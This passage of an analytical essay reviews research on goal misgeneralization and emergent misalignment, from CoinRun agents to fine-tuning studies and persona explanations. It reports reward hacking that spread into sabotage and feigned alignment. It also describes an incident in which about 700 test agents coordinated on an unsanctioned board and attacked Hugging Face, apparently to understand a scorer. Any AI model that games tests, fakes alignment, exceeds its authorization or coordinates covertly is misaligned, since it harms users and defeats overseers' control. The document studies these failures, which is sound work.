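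In another game, a mouse had to find cheese in a maze, and during training the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. They also trained a mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. It isn't clear that this was a mistake, because "reach yellow things" fitted the training mazes as well as "reach diagonal lines". Langosco and colleagues count the choice as misgeneralization only if the designer wanted it to reach lines.

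In a third game, the network used keys to open chests, and only the chests earned points. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers tested the network with twice as many keys as chests, it took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

A player that gets stuck in a corner has also failed, but it isn't pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues separate the two kinds of failure with probabilities. They calculate how likely a route would be if it came from a goal-seeker, averaged over many possible goals, and how likely it would be if it came from a mechanism with no goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the system earns little reward in the new situation and, on average,

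P(route | goal-seeker) > P(route | mechanism without a goal).

On a small grid, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a route to the goal's *old* location was goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for a player that had memorized one path and moved randomly when it started anywhere else. The calculation quickly becomes impractical as environments grow, so it is hard to use it to determine what a language model is pursuing.

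### Familiar goals, and what the network knew

A system can pursue the wrong goal without having any alien concepts, since even a child could state goals like "go right", "go to the top right corner" and "collect keys". These goals are easy to name partly because the researchers designed the games that way, and they acknowledge that other goals might also explain the behaviour. For example, the CoinRun player might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable. The player reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

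It is less clear that the CoinRun network had the *right* concept. Its actor chose the moves, and its critic estimated how many points to expect from each position. The critic's estimates were much higher near the end of a level but about the same whether or not a coin was visible, so the network may have had hardly any concept of a coin. The critic also gave its highest estimates just before the permeable wall, while the actor ran straight through it, so the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin.

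*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter definition, which also requires the system to be *capable* of the intended goal in the new situation. Roughly, this means that a little further tuning would teach the system to do well there, much faster than training from scratch. CoinRun meets this definition only if a little practice with moved coins would be enough to teach the agent to reach them.

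One of Shah and colleagues' own examples is a clearer case of goal misgeneralization. They gave a large language model, Gopher, ten sample conversations in which the model asked for the values of two unknowns and then worked out a sum. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before answering 8. It could do the arithmetic, but it had picked up the goal of asking at least one question first. In another example, developers trained InstructGPT, an early chatbot model, to be helpful, truthful and harmless. Shah and colleagues describe it as pursuing a different goal, to be informative even when the information is harmful.

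In another experiment, a player had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow a partner who knew the order. The researchers then replaced the partner with one who always went the wrong way. The player kept following the partner and losing points, even though it could observe its recent losses.

*CoinRun* (2023) reports a possible remedy. A network using a method called ACE learned to pursue the coin after further training on levels where the coin had been moved, although it received no information about rewards there. Levels where moving right did not lead to the coin were apparently enough for the method to distinguish the two goals. Someone designing a similar method for consent would need situations in which only one of "people agreed" and "nobody complained" is true.

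### Knowing without caring

Knowing what people meant doesn't give an AI a reason to do it. A good fraudster, for example, needs an excellent concept of honesty to predict what his victims will suspect, but he doesn't value honesty. Carlsmith's "schmonest" AI is a different case, because it does care about a concept, though one slightly different from honesty. Some optimists have argued that a very capable AI can't make a dangerous mistake about what we want. They say an AI clever enough to outwit humanity would surely realize that "make people happy" doesn't mean "drug everyone", and an AI too stupid to realize this would be too stupid to threaten anybody. This argument is plausible about what an AI would understand, but it doesn't address what the AI would pursue.

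One reason AI systems might resemble the fraudster is that ordinary training corrects false beliefs more thoroughly than it corrects bad goals. Someone who reasons badly about medicine will probably also reason badly about chemistry, so almost any training that makes a system more capable will tend to improve its reasoning about both. But someone can be indifferent to other people's suffering and still be good at chemistry, so training that makes a system better at chemistry needn't correct that indifference.

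Critics of this view reply that developers can correct goals directly. They can penalize harmful answers just as they penalize wrong predictions, and make finer corrections as the system improves, so a model that learns never to lie could then learn the exceptions. This seems right for behaviour that the developers can judge. But the penalties depend on what the system does. If someone could notice harm in every training case, a system that avoids harm only when someone might notice will score as well as one that always avoids it. Training then rewards both goals equally, just as it did with "get the coin" and "go right".

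Older discussions often assumed that programmers would have to specify an AI's goals before it understood any human concepts, so they couldn't simply tell it to be kind. Language models instead get a usable concept of harm from pretraining, and fine-tuning then has to connect that concept to their behaviour. This should make the developers' job easier, but fine-tuning can also make the connection the wrong way round, so that a model uses the concept to choose harmful actions rather than avoid them.

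### Insecure code and dictators

The best-known example is emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025; a version appeared in *Nature* in 2026), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without telling the user. The models then answered questions unrelated to code in harmful ways, such as by praising dictators and recommending crimes. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate of harmful answers was 20% on eight selected questions but 6% on 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance.

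Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a computer security class. The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. If learning to write insecure code were enough to cause that misbehaviour, these models should have shown it too. The models seem to have responded to what the code meant in context, as a betrayal of the user or as a teaching aid.

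This control doesn't work equally well in all models. When Nadaf trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, on each set, between 1.8% and 5.2% of its answers were misaligned after the ordinary insecure code and between 4.5% and 8.0% after the code for teaching. The expected difference appeared only when Nadaf measured how the first step of training changed the probabilities of misaligned answers. Nadaf also cites Schreiber and Goldstein, who found that emergent misalignment largely fails to reproduce across openly available models.

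The effect is much larger in some bigger models. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four model families on either secure or insecure code. Another model then scored their answers to general questions from 0 to 100 for alignment. GPT-4.1 scored 93.6 after training on secure code and 41.9 after training on insecure code. The other three had smaller gaps, but each was at least 21 points.

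Emergent misalignment resembles goal misgeneralization in that a system learns something that fits its training and competently applies it in situations where nobody wanted it. But it isn't goal misgeneralization in the strict sense, because the training examples reward bad behaviour.

### The persona explanation

Many researchers explain emergent misalignment in terms of personas. By learning to predict human writing, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people, and later training makes it consistently imitate one of them, a helpful assistant. A malicious character would secretly sabotage a user's program, so training on examples of this makes the model imitate a more malicious character, whose bad behaviour isn't limited to code.

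*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) investigates where these characters come from. In four openly available models, the researchers found that misaligned fine-tuning strengthened internal features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. When they strengthened individual features by hand, up to 62% of a well-behaved model's answers became misaligned. They then searched a million web documents for text related to the features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

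Nadaf tested whether such a persona exists before the bad training begins. Nadaf gave an ordinary model the same response twice, once after describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after describing the speaker as cautious. Since the response was identical, the difference in the model's internal activity reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Nadaf repeated this in four subject areas and found that the resulting patterns overlapped far more than random ones would, even though one of the areas was computer code.

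The next step was to remove the shared patterns throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, or to add them to a model that had never been trained on bad advice.

| Model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuned with random patterns removed | 27.5% |
| Fine-tuned with the persona patterns removed | 0.0% |
| Never fine-tuned, persona patterns added strongly | 45.4% |

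Adding a random pattern of the same size to the untouched model produced no misalignment. This is good evidence that the patterns can cause broad misbehaviour in this model and that a version of them existed before the bad training.

Nadaf's results don't show that developers can remove the misbehaviour without side effects. The model without its persona patterns also completely failed to learn the narrow bad advice it was training on, and Nadaf acknowledges that the procedure may have removed its ability to portray a bad character at all. When Nadaf removed the patterns only after fine-tuning, while the model was answering, misalignment fell by just 36%. All these results come from one model. Its developers had already trained it to be an assistant when Nadaf extracted the patterns, so the results don't show whether the patterns came from pretraining.

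### Why the broad lesson is easier

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, investigates why a model trained to give bad medical advice usually becomes misaligned on other subjects too. The researchers produced a narrowly misaligned model only by penalising changes in its behaviour on other subjects. The broad solution fitted the training examples better for a given size of change to the model, and it was more robust to random disturbances. It also had more influence on how the model predicted ordinary text, which suggests that the model already used the broad distinction before it was trained on bad advice.

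A toy model shows how an existing distinction can make the broad lesson easier to learn. Suppose that two dials affect how bad a model's medical advice is. Turning the general dial by one unit makes its advice worse by 3 points in every subject, while turning the medical dial by one unit makes only its medical advice worse, by 1 point. Both dials start at 0, and the training examples call for medical advice that is worse by 1 point. Ordinary training turns each dial in proportion to its effect, so the general dial turns three times as far:

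3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 1.

The general dial produces nine tenths of the change, so advice on law, money and everything else gets worse by 0.9 points, although the examples were all about medicine. If the trainers also penalize any change in the other subjects, the general dial has to stay at 0 and the medical dial has to turn to 1. This narrow solution requires a change of size 1, more than three times the size of the broad one, which is √(0.3² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.32.

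Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to reach a narrower solution without such a penalty. They fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice and varied the schedule that set the size of its training steps over time. No schedule produced a model that learned the financial advice equally well but behaved meaningfully better elsewhere. They tested only two families of schedules this way, but the result supports the idea that it is hard to avoid the broad solution by adjusting the training procedure alone.

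### From cheating on tests to sabotage

Developers can accidentally reward sabotage through reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task, for example by making a program's tests report success when the program doesn't work. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about such tricks and then trained it on real coding tasks where the tricks worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to be aligned, and attempt sabotage when used as a coding agent.

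Ordinary safety training on chat-like conversations made the model behave well in similar conversations, but the model kept misbehaving when it carried out longer tasks on its own. Telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable worked better. The model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to the broader misbehaviour.

As with the code for a security class, the researchers changed what an action meant but left the action much the same. This change should not have affected a model that had learned only the mechanics of cheating. The result is consistent with a model that distinguishes breaking a rule from doing something permitted, and whose later behaviour depends on which of the two it learned to do.

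### Good news and bad news

These experiments offer some reassurance that models' concepts are not alien. People can see what insecure code, reckless medical advice and praise for dictators have in common, although the words and subjects are very different. A model that groups them together, but treats insecure code written for a class differently, seems to have a general concept of wrongdoing that people would recognize. If it had grouped insecure code with short programs, for example, training it on insecure code would not have made it praise dictators. This result is hard to reconcile with the prediction, drawn from core knowledge nativism, that models will have alien values.

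But this general concept also lets the bad behaviour spread. The human-like similarities that helped Wynn and colleagues' learners generalize good lessons to new actions would generalize a bad lesson just as widely. A model with a cruder concept of wrongdoing might have been safer here, because it would have kept writing insecure code without bringing up dictators. Developers therefore can't infer that a model is safe from its human-like concepts alone. They also need to know what training has taught it to do with those concepts.

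If good examples generalize as broadly as bad ones, a little training on them should realign a misaligned model. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports mixed results for three sizes of GPT-4.1. After realignment, the smaller models rated themselves as less harmful, but their answers remained more harmful than these ratings suggested. When trained on code, the smallest model was more harmful after realignment than before.

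### One villain or several?

The persona explanation is less convincing if it means that the model switches completely to a single evil character. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned one model on six kinds of bad examples. They counted the questions that led to at least one harmful answer in ten tries. They also showed each fine-tuned model a description of an aligned AI and one of a misaligned AI, and asked which it resembled.

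| Subject of the bad examples | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Finance, medicine or extreme sports | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Computer security | 0% | 97% |
| Law | 0% | 92% |

The zeros alone don't refute the persona explanation, because a model that has adopted a villain persona might lie about it. But if every subject produces the same persona, the difference between subjects is hard to explain.

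The insecure-code model also comes close to having the right concept without acting on it. Researchers showed it one of its own answers and a substitute, and asked which it would be more likely to give. It picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was fairly harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was harmful. The model could evidently distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones, or at least recognize which ones sounded like a normal assistant, yet it still produced the harmful ones. The evidence isn't conclusive, because all the models, including this one, were poor at predicting how harmful a judge would find their answers. They overestimated the harmfulness of harmless answers and underestimated that of harmful ones.

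Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the bad behaviour spreads more to prompts that resemble the training examples. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 prompts was, in the model's internal activity, from the examples they planned to train on. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to get more evil answers, with an average correlation between distance and evilness of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and training set. When they instructed the original models to act evil, the average correlation was only −0.08, so they conclude that emergent misalignment isn't a general change of persona. But the correlations under this instruction varied widely between models. One model had −0.66, close to its −0.65 after fine-tuning, and another had +0.69.

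Another of their results is stronger evidence against a single evil pattern. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the pattern that distinguished its misaligned answers reduced this to 1.3%, but removing the corresponding pattern found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. The patterns were similar when the training examples were all advice or ordinary chat, and very different when some were code. Rewriting training examples from one format to the other, with the same content, also made them about half as effective on average. Nadaf found a strong common pattern in three misaligned models, but all three had been trained on advice.

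As a further explanation, Costa and Vicente propose that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to represent characters at all. They had models answer a moral questionnaire while playing 100 different people. GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Its answers in the same role also became less consistent. Much of the change occurred even with secure code, which is harmless, but insecure code made it worse. If moral ratings become more extreme in this way, misaligned training may change a model's concepts as well as how it uses them.

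The evidence fits a weaker version of the persona explanation. Models contain general patterns associated with bad characters, and bad training can strengthen them, but how far they spread depends on the training examples and the situation. The main point about concepts still holds because the patterns spread along resemblances that people recognize, though they also spread along superficial ones, such as whether the examples are code.

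### Stating what it represents as false

Training a model on false answers can cause emergent misalignment, even when the answers are as harmless as cooking tips. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. As the mathematical answers went from slightly wrong to nonsensical, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%. The fine-tuned model wrote wrong answers, but it still gave higher probabilities to the true options in multiple-choice questions.

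Very wrong answers differ from slightly wrong ones in many ways, so the researchers also taught the model the same false facts in two ways. For each of twelve recent events, they generated one set of examples by instructing a model to assert a false outcome and never admit it was false. They generated the other set by giving a model instructions that described a world in which the false outcome had really happened. The second set caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. With the first set, misalignment was greatest when the trained model's internal activity still marked the true outcome as true, with a correlation of 0.96 across the events.

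This looks like the difference between lying and being mistaken. On that interpretation, the model has something like a concept of honesty separate from accuracy, and training it to violate honesty on one subject affects its behaviour on others. The interpretation isn't certain, because the two sets also differed in wording. The result also limits what developers can learn from persona measurements, because patterns for traits such as dishonesty and manipulativeness were about equally strong in both sets, although one caused more misalignment. A filter for harmful content flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset.

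### The breach of Hugging Face

One incident shows how hard it can be to tell whether an AI has a bad concept or is disregarding a good one. Between July 11 and 13, 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried out the attack.

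METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. Around 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scorer worked rather than stealing the answers.

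These findings support the view that the agents were competently pursuing a goal other than the one OpenAI intended. A system that had only malfunctioned would not have coordinated an attack on this scale. The agents' interest in the scorer also suggests that the score influenced their behaviour, much as keys influenced the player that had more of them than it could use.

The findings don't show whether the agents misjudged what was authorized or disregarded it. An agent in a hacking test has good reason to think that breaking into *some* computers is allowed. It might assume that this permission covers any computer that seems relevant to the test, and it would then have as much reason to study the scorer as an agent that knew the attack was forbidden. The agents' use of an unsanctioned board is ambiguous for the same reason, since they may not have realized it was unsanctioned. About 500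 agents stayed out of the attack, but this doesn't help much to resolve the question, because they might have recognized a limit or just been busy with something else.

The evidence of disregard would be stronger if an agent had written that Hugging Face was off limits and then decided to attack it anyway. Researchers could also repeat the test in a closed simulation and tell the agents explicitly which computers they may not touch. If the attacks stopped, misjudgment would be the more likely explanation. If agents that could correctly list the forbidden computers still attacked them, a better concept of authorization would not solve the problem.

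### Telling the failures apart

The same method works for consent. Suppose a system produces 100 audiobooks and could save money on each one by copying a narrator's voice without permission. It does so 30 times. In separate conversations, researchers describe those 30 cases to the system and ask whether the narrator consented. If it answers "yes" in 28 of them, it probably has a faulty concept of consent. If it instead answers "no" in 28 of them, it can apply the concept correctly but doesn't act on it, and teaching it more about what consent means is unlikely to help.

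A correct answer in conversation doesn't prove that the system was using the concept when it acted, since the question may have activated the concept. Claude Haiku, for example, became more honest after training made ethical concepts more active before it answered. Developers can check by having the system state, just before it decides whether to copy the narrator, whether she has consented. If it then stops copying her, they need to make the concept active whenever it matters. If it still copies her, they need to change its goals.

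The table sets out four ways in which a system might come to copy the narrator's voice without her consent.

| Failure | Observation that would reveal it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing concept | It does no better than chance on plain cases of consent, even after an explanation and a little extra training | Much more training material about consent, including people's reasons |
| Different boundary | It makes the same mistake repeatedly on cases that people agree about, such as the holiday photograph | Counterexamples that separate the concept from its substitute, such as public recordings used without permission |
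| Different extension to new cases | It judges familiar cases correctly but fails on matched pairs about a new situation, such as the dancer and the robot | More varied cases, and a requirement to ask people when the answer is unsettled |
| Concept not acted on | It says correctly that the narrator hasn't consented, then copies her voice when that helps it reach its goal | Training that rewards respecting consent when this is costly, and limits on what the system can do until it passes such tests |
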